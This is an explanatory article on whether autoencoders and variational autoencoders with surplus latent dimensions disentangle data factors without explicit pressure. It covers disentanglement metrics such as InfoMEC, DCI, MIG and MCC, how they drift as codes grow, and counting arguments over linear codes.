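# Whether models with more latent dimensions than data factors disentangle without explicit pressure

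## What are data factors, latent dimensions and disentanglement?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies useful ways to encode data such as images and sound. Much of the field assumes that a few independently varying quantities, called factors, together generate each observation. In a photograph, these might be an object's position, its colour and the direction of the light. A model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a code, and each number is a latent dimension. A code is disentangled, roughly, when each latent dimension responds to a single factor, and entangled when some respond to several.

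K is the number of factors and D is the number of latent dimensions. In the usual experiments, D is larger than K. One view is that a model with extra dimensions is unlikely to represent each factor in its own dimensions unless something in its training encourages this.

### A blob in four numbers

For example, a dataset might contain small black images, each showing one soft white blob. The blob's horizontal position h and vertical position v vary independently, and nothing else changes between images, so there are K = 2 data factors. If the code has four numbers, z₁ to z₄, then D = 4 and two latent dimensions are surplus.

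An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder computes the four numbers from an image, and the decoder computes an image from only those four numbers. A reconstruction loss measures how far the output is from the original, for instance as the squared difference summed over all pixels. Training adjusts both networks to make that loss small across the whole set, without any labels or other explicit information about h and v.

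Many codes do this job equally well. The encoder could output (h, v, 0, 0), or it could output (h + v, h − v, 0, 0), from which the decoder recovers h as half the sum of the first two numbers and v as half their difference. It could also use all four numbers, as in (h + v, h − v, h + 2v, 2h − v). A decoder flexible enough to undo the arithmetic reaches the same reconstruction loss with all three codes, but only (h, v, 0, 0) is disentangled. Under the second code, for example, changing z₁ alone moves the blob diagonally.

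The example comes from *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* by Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018). They trained a standard variational autoencoder on blob images and found the two positions spread over four latent dimensions. The β-VAE, a variant with a much heavier penalty, used two. A latent dimension that carries several factors lacks modularity, while a factor spread over several latent dimensions lacks compactness. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers have not settled on one formal definition of disentanglement. They work from the intuition that a change in one factor should change one part of the code.

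### The variational autoencoder

Most of the research on this question uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It differs from a plain autoencoder in having a noisy code. For each image and each latent dimension the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training maximises, on average over the images x,

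L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the true image, averaged over the noise. It is the reconstruction loss with its sign reversed. In the second term, q(z | x) is the posterior, the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for one image. The prior p(z) is fixed and the same for every image. It consists of D independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the posterior departs from the prior, and the whole subtracted quantity is called the KL term. Kingma and Welling derived L(x) as a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model.

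The posterior in the standard VAE is a diagonal Gaussian, meaning that the noise in each latent dimension is independent of the noise in the others. Kingma and Welling describe this as a simplifying choice that their method does not require. It has a convenient effect on the KL term, which splits into a sum with one piece per latent dimension:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This piece is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every image, the dimension passes only noise to the decoder and is effectively switched off. A dimension that carries information about the input is called active, and its average KL is always above zero. Suppose z₁ tracks h with σ = 0.1, and the means are spread so that z₁ has variance 1 overall. Then μ² averages 0.99 and the average KL is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Halving σ while keeping the overall variance at 1 adds ln 2 nats, or one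 bit. Greater precision therefore improves the objective only when it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL penalty.

Burgess and colleagues describe the latent dimensions as a set of noisy channels and the KL term as an upper bound on the information that passes through them. Because the VAE loss includes this term, it penalizes the use of a surplus dimension, which a plain autoencoder's loss does not.

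### Why codes have more dimensions than factors

The simplest reason is that nobody knows K in advance. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, objected that most earlier methods needed to know the number or nature of the factors beforehand, which they called infeasible in the real world. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *ARD-VAE*, report that practitioners still often set the size of the code by trial and error because the true number is generally unknown for real data. One simulation in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) mimics this situation by fitting six latent components to data with three.

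A code with too few dimensions also does more obvious damage than one with too many. If D = 1 in the blob example, a single number has to describe a point in a plane. The model can keep h and lose v, blend the two, or trace a line that folds back and forth across the image. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) lists these three outcomes, suppression, mixing and folding, for VAEs with too few dimensions. Even D = K can be too few. An angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, and a single latent dimension can't represent that without a jump. When Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE on rotating shapes, it used two latent dimensions for rotation, which seemed to act as a sine and a cosine.

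By contrast, Kingma and Welling found that superfluous latent dimensions did not lead to overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the bound. This suggested that a large D was safe, at least for modelling the data. Saha and colleagues, however, treat a wrongly sized code as a source of inaccurate models.

K is hard to determine for real data. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that real data probably have far more factors than any practical code has dimensions, so D is much smaller than K. Factors can also depend on one another. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) states that if k independent constraints tie d factors together, only d − k of them can vary freely. For example, a blob confined to a diagonal line has two coordinates but K = 1. The question of surplus dimensions is therefore clearest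 on artificial data, where the experimenter sets K.

Three test sets recur. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains white two-dimensional shapes on a black background and is meant as a "unit test" for disentanglement. Its description lists six factors, but only five vary because the colour is always white. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains rendered scenes of one object in a coloured room. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) presents MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects on the end of a robotic arm and two simulated versions of the same scenes.

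| Test set | Factors, with number of values | K | Images | Surplus if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 5 | 737,280 | 5 |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 6 | 480,000 | 4 |
| MPI3D (each version) | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 7 | 1,036,800 | 3 |

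In each set, every combination of values appears exactly once, so the factors are independent. The last column uses ten latent dimensions because most experiments do. Higgins and colleagues used ten in 2016 for an early version of the sprites data, in which they counted four factors. Locatello and colleagues used ten for all of the more than 14,000 models in their comparison and called this a standard choice.

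### Explicit pressure and implicit bias

The hope that compression would separate factors is older than the VAE. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that a main task of the sensory brain is to reduce redundancy, the capacity that a channel wastes when parts of its message predict other parts. A code with statistically independent components has no such redundancy. In *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, Ridgeway (2016) gives the example of a set of coloured shapes, for which no other description is as compact and easy to read as "shape and colour". If independent factors generated the data, the most compact code ought to consist of those factors. However, Ridgeway also notes that principal component analysis, the classical linear method for finding uncorrelated components, determines its code only up to a rotation, so other codes are equally valid.

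Mathieu and colleagues trace the idea from there through independent component analysis, a statistical method for unmixing signals, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work on autoencoders. Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent gave it its modern form in their review *Representation Learning* (2012), where they recommended disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They also asked whether disentangling requires anything more than maximising likelihood under a good model, and left the question open. Four years later, Higgins and colleagues applied Barlow's principle to the VAE by increasing the weight of the KL term.

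Bengio and his co-authors were in effect asking which inductive biases separation needs. An inductive bias is anything in a model, its training or its data that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Some of these biases are explicit pressure, meaning a loss term, constraint or source of information that someone added to separate the factors. Examples are a penalty on statistical dependence between latent dimensions and labels that give the blob's true position. Others are implicit biases, which come from the architecture, the loss or the optimiser, though nobody put them there to separate the factors. The comparison by Locatello and colleagues makes a similar distinction, since it varied the regularisers and their strength but held the architecture and the optimiser fixed.

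The KL term is a borderline case of explicit pressure. Kingma and Welling derived it from a likelihood bound, without aiming to separate factors, whereas Higgins and colleagues increased its weight to push the latent dimensions towards independence. Its effect is also disputed. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes controlling how much information a code carries from shaping how that information is arranged across dimensions, and the KL term mostly does the former. Mathieu and colleagues showed that, with the usual prior, rotating the code leaves the objective unchanged if the noise can rotate with it, so the objective gives h and v no advantage over the two diagonals.

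In the standard VAE, though, the noise cannot always rotate freely, because the posterior must stay diagonal. Burgess and colleagues proposed that this restriction helps align the latent dimensions with the factors. Kalinin agrees that the shape of the posterior can align structure in the code with the code's axes, but warns that alignment alone does not imply separate factors.

A workable convention is to count the KL term at its original weight as an implicit bias, and any increase in that weight to encourage separation as explicit pressure. By that convention, a standard VAE that separates h from v does so without explicit pressure, although the KL term still acts as an implicit bias.

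### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The claim that surplus dimensions hinder disentanglement can mean two things. The weak form is that when D exceeds K, fitting the data well does not guarantee that each factor gets its own latent dimensions. The strong form is that the surplus itself makes separation less likely, so fewer training runs would separate the factors if D were raised while the data, architecture, loss and training procedure stayed the same.

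The weak form says only that disentanglement is not guaranteed, so one entangled code that fits equally well is enough to establish it. For the plain autoencoder, (h + v, h − v, 0, 0) is such a code. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that, for any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to re-encode them so that every new number depends on every factor while the distributions of the code and the data stay unchanged. Their proof uses as many latent dimensions as factors. The weak form therefore holds even without surplus dimensions, so it cannot show that the surplus causes entanglement. A trained model that happens to separate its factors does not refute the weak form either, because some helpful bias may have produced the separation.

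The strong form of the claim is about how often models disentangle, so an existence proof cannot settle it. Testing it requires experiments that vary only D, repeat the training from many random starting points, and use a score that does not itself drift as D grows. Large comparisons with D fixed at ten cannot test it. Within them, comparing dSprites, which has a surplus of five dimensions, with MPI3D, which has a surplus of three, does not isolate the effect of the surplus, because the images also differ.

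Higgins and colleagues reported in 2016 that larger codes needed a heavier KL term to disentangle, which is an early hint in favour of the strong form. But they rescaled the weight by the size of the code before comparing, so the result does not isolate the effect of the surplus. It would be evidence against the strong form if training reliably switched off unneeded dimensions. A ten-dimensional code for dSprites could then end up with the same active dimensions as a smaller one, and the surplus would make little difference. If the strong form holds for the blob images, four-number codes should separate h from v less often than two-number codes trained in the same way, which is easy to check.

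## What would full disentanglement mean when dimensions outnumber factors?

Testing for disentanglement requires a definition of success for a code with more dimensions than the data has factors. Researchers usually split disentanglement into properties they can measure separately. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) calls a code modular if each latent dimension conveys information about at most one factor, and compact if only one or a few dimensions carry a given factor. A third property, recoverability, means that some function of the whole code returns the value of every factor. Full disentanglement requires all three properties, with exactly one dimension per factor.

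No one of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose two factors, a and b, each take whole-number values from 0 to 9. The code (a, a, a, a) is modular but omits b. The code (10a + b, 0, 0, 0) is compact and preserves both factors, but its first dimension encodes both, so it isn't modular. The code (a, a, b, b) is modular and preserves both factors, but it isn't compact.

Recoverability, one part of the definition, tends to improve with a larger code. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, trained plain autoencoders of several sizes on the photographs in MPI3D, where K = 7, and trained small neural networks to predict the factors from the codes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 with five latent dimensions, 0.92 with seven, 0.99 with ten and 1.0 with a hundred. Seven dimensions were therefore not quite enough for seven factors in practice. Eastwood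 and colleagues suggest that larger codes may be easier to optimise.

### Four codes for two factors

The other two properties are easiest to compare on small examples. Each of these codes stores two independent factors in four latent dimensions:

- (a, b, 0, 0)
- (a, a, b, b)
- (sin a, cos a, b, 0), where a is an angle
- (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b)

Both factors can be recovered exactly from all four. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) scores codes with a set of metrics called InfoMEC, made up of InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness (how well a simple, usually linear, model predicts the factors from the code) and InfoC for compactness.

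InfoM and InfoC rest on mutual information. The entropy H(s) of a factor s is the uncertainty about its value, and the mutual information I(s; z) is the amount by which knowing the latent dimension z reduces that uncertainty. Dividing one by the other gives NMI = I(s; z) / H(s), the fraction of the factor's entropy that the dimension removes. Write NMIᵢⱼ for factor i and dimension j, and A for the number of active dimensions. Then

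InfoM = [ (1/A) Σⱼ (maxᵢ NMIᵢⱼ / Σᵢ NMIᵢⱼ) − 1/K ] / (1 − 1/K)

InfoC = [ (1/K) Σᵢ (maxⱼ NMIᵢⱼ / Σⱼ NMIᵢⱼ) − 1/A ] / (1 − 1/A).

InfoM measures the average share of a dimension's information that concerns its main factor, and InfoC measures the average share of the information about a factor that is in that factor's main dimension. The subtractions and divisions rescale both averages so that the worst possible value is 0 and the best is 1.

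In (a, b, 0, 0), excluding the two zeros leaves A = 2. Each remaining dimension contains all the information about one factor and none about the other, so every ratio is 1 and both scores are 1.

In (a, a, b, b), all four dimensions are active and none mixes factors, so InfoM is still 1. But each factor is encoded in two dimensions, so its main dimension holds only half of the total information about it, and InfoC = (1/2 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 1/3.

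The code with sine and cosine has three active dimensions and again an InfoM of 1. Knowing only the sine or only the cosine of an angle usually leaves two possible angles. If a takes 40 equally spaced values, its entropy is 5.32 bits, and the sine or cosine alone gives 4.37 of those bits, an NMI of 0.82. The two are equally informative, so the ratio for a is 1/2. The ratio for b is 1, so the average is 3/4 and InfoC = (3/4 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 5/8.

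The code made of sums and differences scores 0 on both if a and b have the same symmetric distribution, because each dimension is then equally informative about both factors and each factor is spread equally across the dimensions. A linear model still recovers both factors perfectly, so the code would get full marks for explicitness. The sine and cosine code keeps the factors apart, but linear regression from its two numbers explains only about 61% of the variance of a continuous angle, even though the arctangent function recovers the angle exactly. How easily a simple model can recover the factors is therefore a different question from whether the code keeps them apart.

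These scores require dropping the inactive dimensions first. Otherwise, a dimension that is always zero would contribute zero divided by zero to InfoM or, in practice, an arbitrary ratio of small estimation errors. For continuous codes, Hsu and colleagues drop any dimension whose range over the test images is less than a twentieth of the widest dimension's range, a threshold they call heuristic. It only approximates the definition of an active dimension, because a dimension with a narrow range can still carry information if it has very little noise.

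### Why the surplus dimensions have to switch off

Hsu and colleagues remark that perfect modularity and perfect compactness are incompatible when active dimensions outnumber factors. In a perfectly modular code, each active dimension belongs to exactly one factor, so if there are more active dimensions than factors, at least two must encode the same factor. Perfect compactness allows at most K dimensions to carry the K factors. When the factors account for everything in the images, a further dimension can carry information about the input only by repeating a factor or mixing several. A code can therefore satisfy both requirements only if the D − K surplus dimensions carry no information.

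Eastwood and colleagues' ideal is a one-to-one match between factors and latent dimensions, with any extra units "dead." Of the four codes above, only (a, b, 0, 0) meets it.

The argument concerns perfect scores, but a model can come close to one even if its surplus dimensions still carry a little information. If each factor appears as c exact copies, InfoC reduces to (K − 1) / (cK − 1), where K is the number of factors. With two copies of each of the five dSprites factors, that is 4/9, or 0.44. If each second dimension instead had only a hundredth of the main one's mutual information, InfoC would be 0.99.

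Scores that compare one dimension with one factor at a time cannot detect some kinds of mixing. Suppose that a and b are independent angles, each spread evenly over a full turn, and that a surplus dimension stores the difference between them, wrapped to stay within one turn. The difference is statistically independent of each angle alone, so its NMI with each is zero, even though the dimension responds to both.

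Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include compactness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, argue that once one latent dimension reliably models a factor, the others need not be informative about it. Ridgeway and Mozer would leave compactness out. They grant that it makes a code easier to interpret but warn that searching for a minimal code can trap training in poor local optima, whereas a code that allows redundancy has many equivalent solutions. Hsu and colleagues rank compactness a distant third among their properties, and one of their models reached an InfoM of 0.99 on 3D Shapes with an InfoC of only 0.53.

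If full disentanglement requires compactness, a model with surplus dimensions must encode each factor in only one dimension and leave the rest uninformative. If it doesn't, the surplus dimensions can also encode factors as long as none of them mixes factors, so (a, a, b, b) counts as fully disentangled. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) states that without explicit encouragement, high-dimensional models have trouble learning a fully disentangled code, especially when there are fewer factors than dimensions. But MED, the paper's own score, which is also based on mutual information, gives a perfect score to a 1,000-dimensional code that alternates between a and b, because it measures modularity and ignores duplication.

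The paper also proposes a way to score partial success. For each factor, the procedure keeps the k most modular dimensions among those that mainly carry that factor. It then scores only the dimensions it kept. With five factors and k = 2, that is at most ten dimensions out of 1,000. A good score shows that the code contains some clean dimensions, but it doesn't measure the rest, and finding the subset requires the true factor values.

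### Factors that need more than one dimension

So far each factor has needed only one latent dimension, but an angle can need two, as with the rotating shapes of Higgins and colleagues. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained small autoencoders with one latent dimension on points spaced evenly around a circle. The angle alone identifies every point, so D = K = 1 ought to be enough.

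A one-dimensional code cannot represent every point on the circle accurately, because the encoder is a continuous function. Two arcs connect the point with the lowest code value to the point with the highest, and the code passes through every intermediate value along each arc. Each of those values therefore belongs to two different points, and the decoder can reproduce only one of them. In the experiments, training made one arc as long as possible and squeezed the other into a short break, where the reconstruction error was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. The break fell where the training data were sparse, if they were sparse anywhere. Otherwise, its location depended on the random start of training.

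With two latent dimensions, reconstruction was near-perfect. This is a weak test, since the inputs were pairs of coordinates and the network only had to copy them, but the sine and cosine together do give a continuous code for any angle. The same difficulty appears with more factors. Two coordinates locate a point on a sphere, but a two-dimensional code left a hole in the sphere where errors were again about 1,000 times larger than elsewhere.

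The KL term creates an additional problem for VAEs. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard VAE may arrange the codes for a periodic factor in a ring around the origin. The KL term pulls those codes towards the centre, and if its weight is high enough the ring collapses. On images of rotated and cyclically shifted handwritten digits, models whose latent coordinates matched the shape of the factors outperformed a standard VAE at every practically relevant KL weight. Even with two ordinary dimensions available, a model may not learn a clean ring. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023), an encoder computed two numbers from images of a rotating L-shaped block and projected them onto a circle. Sometimes the path of the two numbers crossed itself in a figure of eight, which left jumps in the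 resulting angle.

A code can therefore need more dimensions than there are factors. In dSprites, orientation covers a full turn in 40 steps, so a continuous code needs two dimensions for it. If the other four factors need one each, the code needs six dimensions for K = 5, and a model with ten has four spare dimensions, not five. The three hue factors in 3D Shapes are also periodic, but each takes only ten values. In Batson and colleagues' experiments, the bad point appeared once the circle had 15 or more training points. With fewer, the break could fall between two neighbouring points, where there were no data to reconstruct. Ten hues might fit on a line for the same reason, although the threshold of 15 applied to one small network and one training procedure.

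Limited precision can have a similar effect. In the models of Hsu and colleagues, each latent dimension takes one of only ten values, so a factor with 40 values needs at least two dimensions. Some factors can't be recovered from the images, however many dimensions the code has. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* points out that a square in dSprites looks the same at 0° and 180°.

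Under the strict definition, a single angle among the factors rules out full disentanglement for a continuous code, even if the model has no flaw. Ridgeway and Mozer used this example to argue against requiring compactness, because encoding an angle as its sine and cosine keeps 359° close to 1°. A fairer standard gives each factor its own group of dimensions, as small as the factor allows, and counts only the remaining dimensions as surplus.

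### DCI, MIG and MCC

Most published results use other scores. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond roughly to modularity, compactness and recoverability. A "disentanglement score" in a results table may thus be a measure of modularity alone. To compute it, the evaluator trains a predictor, called a probe, for each factor and records how much each latent dimension contributes to the prediction. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of dimension i for factor j, scaled so that the values for each factor add up to 1. Dividing row i by its own total turns it into a distribution over factors, and the disentanglement of that dimension is

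Dᵢ = 1 − H(row i),

where H is the entropy with logarithms to base K. It is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so inactive dimensions drop out by themselves. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with base D. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, credits DCI with this handling of dead dimensions but notes that the usual probe, a random forest, needs careful tuning and made DCI the slowest metric in the comparison.

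Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the two latent dimensions that have the highest mutual information with it, subtracts the lower value from the higher, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors. Chen and colleagues chose a gap because it is small both when the dimensions are rotated mixtures of factors and when several dimensions duplicate one factor. The result also depends on how the evaluator estimates mutual information. Locatello and colleagues used the mean code, without noise, for each of 10,000 images and sorted the values of each latent dimension into 20 bins.

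The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different latent dimension to make the correlations as strong as possible, then averages their absolute values. *Who Guards the Guardians?* surveyed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² (the share of a factor's variance that a regression from the code explains) and two on DCI.

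The four codes show how much these scores can differ. The table assumes exact mutual information, a probe that splits importance evenly between equally useful dimensions, and factors distributed uniformly over their ranges, with the angle covering a full turn.

| Code | InfoM | InfoC | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MIG | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
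| (a, a, b, b) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| (sin a, cos a, b, 0) | 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

MIG is 0 both for a code made of exact duplicates and for one in which every dimension mixes both factors. It would be 1 for the code (10a + b, 0, 0, 0), which packs both factors into one number, because no other dimension carries information about either factor. MCC doesn't penalize duplicates, and it is 0.71 for a code with no modular dimensions, since a sum of two independent factors still correlates fairly well with each of them. The completeness scores for duplicates also depend on the probe, and the 0.50 would rise to 1 if the probe used only one copy of each factor.

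### How the scores drift as the code grows

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (February 2026) tested metrics on codes constructed by formula from known factors. It used five independent factors and 1,000 samples, and increased D/K, the ratio of code dimensions to factors. Because no model was trained, any change in a score as the code grew had to come from the metric or the construction.

One construction made every latent dimension a linear mixture of the factors. Its DCI disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 at D/K = 1.5 to about 0.80 at D/K = 10, although a good measure of modularity should stay low however many such mixtures the code contains. Another construction gave each factor its own group of dimensions. With two dimensions per factor, these were the sine and cosine; with more, they were a set of intervals, only one of which was active at a time. These codes were modular throughout,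 and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. MCC, however, fell from about 0.85 at D/K = 2 to about 0.65 at D/K = 10, because it counts only one dimension per factor and each dimension held less of the factor as D/K grew. DCI, MCC and R² all remained stable only for codes made of rescaled copies of the factors.

A probe that ignores most of a wide code would explain the rise in DCI. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* works through a simplified case with one dimension for factor a, one for factor b, and D − 2 dimensions that each average the two. Suppose the probe for each factor relies on that factor's own dimension and one randomly chosen average. The two probes choose the same average with probability 1/(D − 2), so in a wide code each average in use almost always appears to encode a single factor. The expected score therefore approaches 1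 even though nearly all of the dimensions are mixtures.

The same paper reports the effect in real networks. On dSprites, an untrained network with 1,000 latent dimensions and random weights got a DCI disentanglement score of 19.8 out of 100, while a trained VAE variant with ten dimensions got 12.3. MIG was biased the other way. On 3D Shapes, an untrained network with ten dimensions got a MIG score of 6.7, while a trained one with 1,000 dimensions got 5.2.

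MCC also depends on sample size. *Who Guards the Guardians?* reports an MCC of 0.83 for a code of pure noise with half as many dimensions as samples. With enough dimensions, some dimension will correlate with any given factor by chance, and the paper's analysis puts the resulting floor at roughly √(2 ln D / n) or higher for D dimensions and n samples. The floor is only about 0.02 for ten dimensions and 10,000 images, but with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred labelled examples, chance correlations can dominate the score.

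These effects complicate any test of whether surplus dimensions make separation less likely. A drop in MIG as D grows could mean that the model is mixing factors or only that it is making harmless copies. A rise in DCI disentanglement could mean that the model is separating factors better or that the probe has more mixtures to choose from. An experiment that varies D therefore needs to report modularity, compactness and recoverability separately, as *Measuring Disentanglement* also advises. It should also report the number of active dimensions and, for comparison, the score of a random code of the same size.

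Older comparisons between models that all have ten latent dimensions are much more reliable than comparisons between a model with ten dimensions and one with 1,000, whichever of the two comes out ahead. With ten dimensions, D/K is 2 on dSprites, about 1.7 on 3D Shapes and about 1.4 on MPI3D. At a ratio of 2, all the metrics in the constructed tests still distinguished entangled codes from disentangled ones. Those tests didn't include noisy codes like those a VAE produces, although evaluators often score the mean code, which has no noise.

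## Why might a model mix the factors, and are spare dimensions to blame?

One argument for blaming spare dimensions is that a model can encode the same data perfectly in many ways, but only a few keep the factors apart. Each extra dimension makes such encodings rarer. The argument is easiest to state exactly for linear encodings, in which every latent dimension is a weighted sum of the factors.

### Counting the linear codes

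A linear code maps a column vector s of K factors to a column vector z of D latent dimensions by z = Bs, where B is a D × K matrix. Row j of B contains the weights of the factors in latent dimension j. For the code (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b), the rows of B are (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Suppose that D is at least K and that B has full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. A decoder can then recover the factors exactly by computing

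s = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀz,

since substituting Bs for z gives back s. Once it has s, a flexible decoder can produce the image. Every full-rank B therefore allows perfect reconstruction, and the reconstruction loss can't favour one over another. B has DK entries, and almost every choice of them has full rank, so the perfect linear codes form a family with DK dimensions.

A modular code allows only one nonzero weight per row. Building one with every dimension active means assigning a factor to each latent dimension, using every factor at least once, and then choosing the D nonzero weights freely. Each assignment gives a separate D-dimensional piece of the family. For K = 2 there are 2ᴰ − 2 assignments, which is 2 for D = 2 and 1,022 for D = 10. However many there are, together they have no volume (measure zero) in the larger family, just as a thousand lines have no area in a plane. A matrix B drawn from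 any continuous distribution would therefore have zero probability of giving an exactly modular code.

Each row has K − 1 weights that must equal zero, so the shortfall in dimensions is DK − D = D(K − 1). Every extra latent dimension adds another K − 1 such conditions. Full disentanglement is even stricter because it allows only K nonzero weights in the whole matrix, and the surplus rows must be zero.

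| Factors K | Latent dimensions D | Dimensions of the family of perfect linear codes | Dimensions of the modular pieces | Dimensions of the fully disentangled pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

### How quickly the odds fall

Exact modularity has probability zero for every D, so comparing different values of D requires some tolerance. As an illustration, not a model of training, suppose K = 2 and the factors a and b have equal variance. Each row of B is an arrow in a plane with axes a and b. Each arrow points in a random direction, independent of the others, and a row counts as clean if it lies within 10 degrees of an axis. In a clean row, the minor factor has at most 18% of the main factor's weight and contributes at most 3% of the variance.

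An arrow can point either way along two axes, so the clean directions cover 4 × 20 = 80 of the 360 degrees, or 2/9. All D rows are clean with probability (2/9)ᴰ. In some of those cases every row lies along the same axis and the code has almost lost the other factor. Excluding them gives

P = (2/9)ᴰ × (1 − 2¹⁻ᴰ).

This is about 2.5% for D = 2, 0.21% for D = 4 and 3 in 10 million for D = 10.

These figures seem to support the strong form of the claim, in which the surplus itself makes separation less likely. But they depend on requiring every row to be clean. *Who Guards the Guardians?* defines success more leniently when a code has surplus dimensions. A code identifies the factors if it contains one suitable latent dimension for each of them, whatever the remaining dimensions do. In the illustration, the chance that at least one row lies near each axis is

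1 − 2(8/9)ᴰ + (7/9)ᴰ,

which rises from 2.5% for D = 2 to 12% for D = 4 and 47% for D = 10. A wide random code is more likely to contain a clean dimension for each factor and much less likely to consist only of clean dimensions. The lenient definition is less useful in practice, though, because somebody still has to find the clean dimensions without knowing the factors.

### Training is not a random draw

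The counting argument also predicts failure when there are no surplus dimensions. Modular codes have measure zero when D = K too, and nearly modular codes become rarer as K grows. With K = 5, only about 0.17% of directions lie within 10 degrees of an axis, so five random rows would form a nearly modular code, with one row for each factor, less than once in a quadrillion draws. If training chose codes at random, nobody would have seen a network separate five factors.

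Trained networks do sometimes separate their factors. *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) compares two networks with the same hyperparameters and training method but different starting weights. Only one learned a nearly perfectly disentangled code. The paper attributes such differences partly to the rotational symmetry of the VAE's prior and calls the outcome somewhat random. Still, training evidently favours some codes over others. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) links the successes of VAEs to a tendency to give each latent dimension its own direction of change in the image.

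An ordinary training choice can change the set of solutions for a linear autoencoder. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) analyses networks whose encoder and decoder are each a single matrix. Multiplying the code by any invertible matrix and the decoder by that matrix's inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Such a network therefore finds the space spanned by the data's principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, but not the directions themselves.

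Adding an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, leaves only rotations and reflections of the latent code as equally good alternatives. For a ten-dimensional code, this reduces the family of solutions from 100 dimensions to 45. Kunin and colleagues became interested when an earlier paper surprised them by reporting that trained linear autoencoders reveal the principal directions. They checked that paper's source code and found that the training had used an L2 penalty, as is common, and that the penalty had acted as an implicit bias.

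The L2 penalty doesn't distinguish the disentangled four-number code from exact duplicates or thorough mixtures. Suppose a linear network takes a and b directly as its two inputs. Its encoder weights are then the entries of B, and its decoder is a matrix C with CB equal to the identity. The smallest possible sum of squared weights in B and C is 4, and the codes (a, b, 0, 0), (a, a, b, b)/√2 and (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b)/2 all attain it.

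However, the penalty does make a nearly modular code more likely. When D = 2, it makes the two rows of B perpendicular, so if one row lies within 10 degrees of an axis, the other lies within 10 degrees of the other axis. If all rotations are equally likely, the chance of a nearly modular code rises from 2.5% to 22%.

A small change to the penalty, from squares to absolute values, has a much larger effect. The lowest totals for the three codes, after rescaling, are then 4, 5.7 and 8, and (a, b, 0, 0) is the only minimum, apart from reordering the dimensions and changing signs. A set of codes with measure zero has become the only solution, provided that training finds the minimum. Narrowing the choice this way recovers a and b only because the inputs already separate them. If the inputs were (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the same penalty would select those two mixtures.

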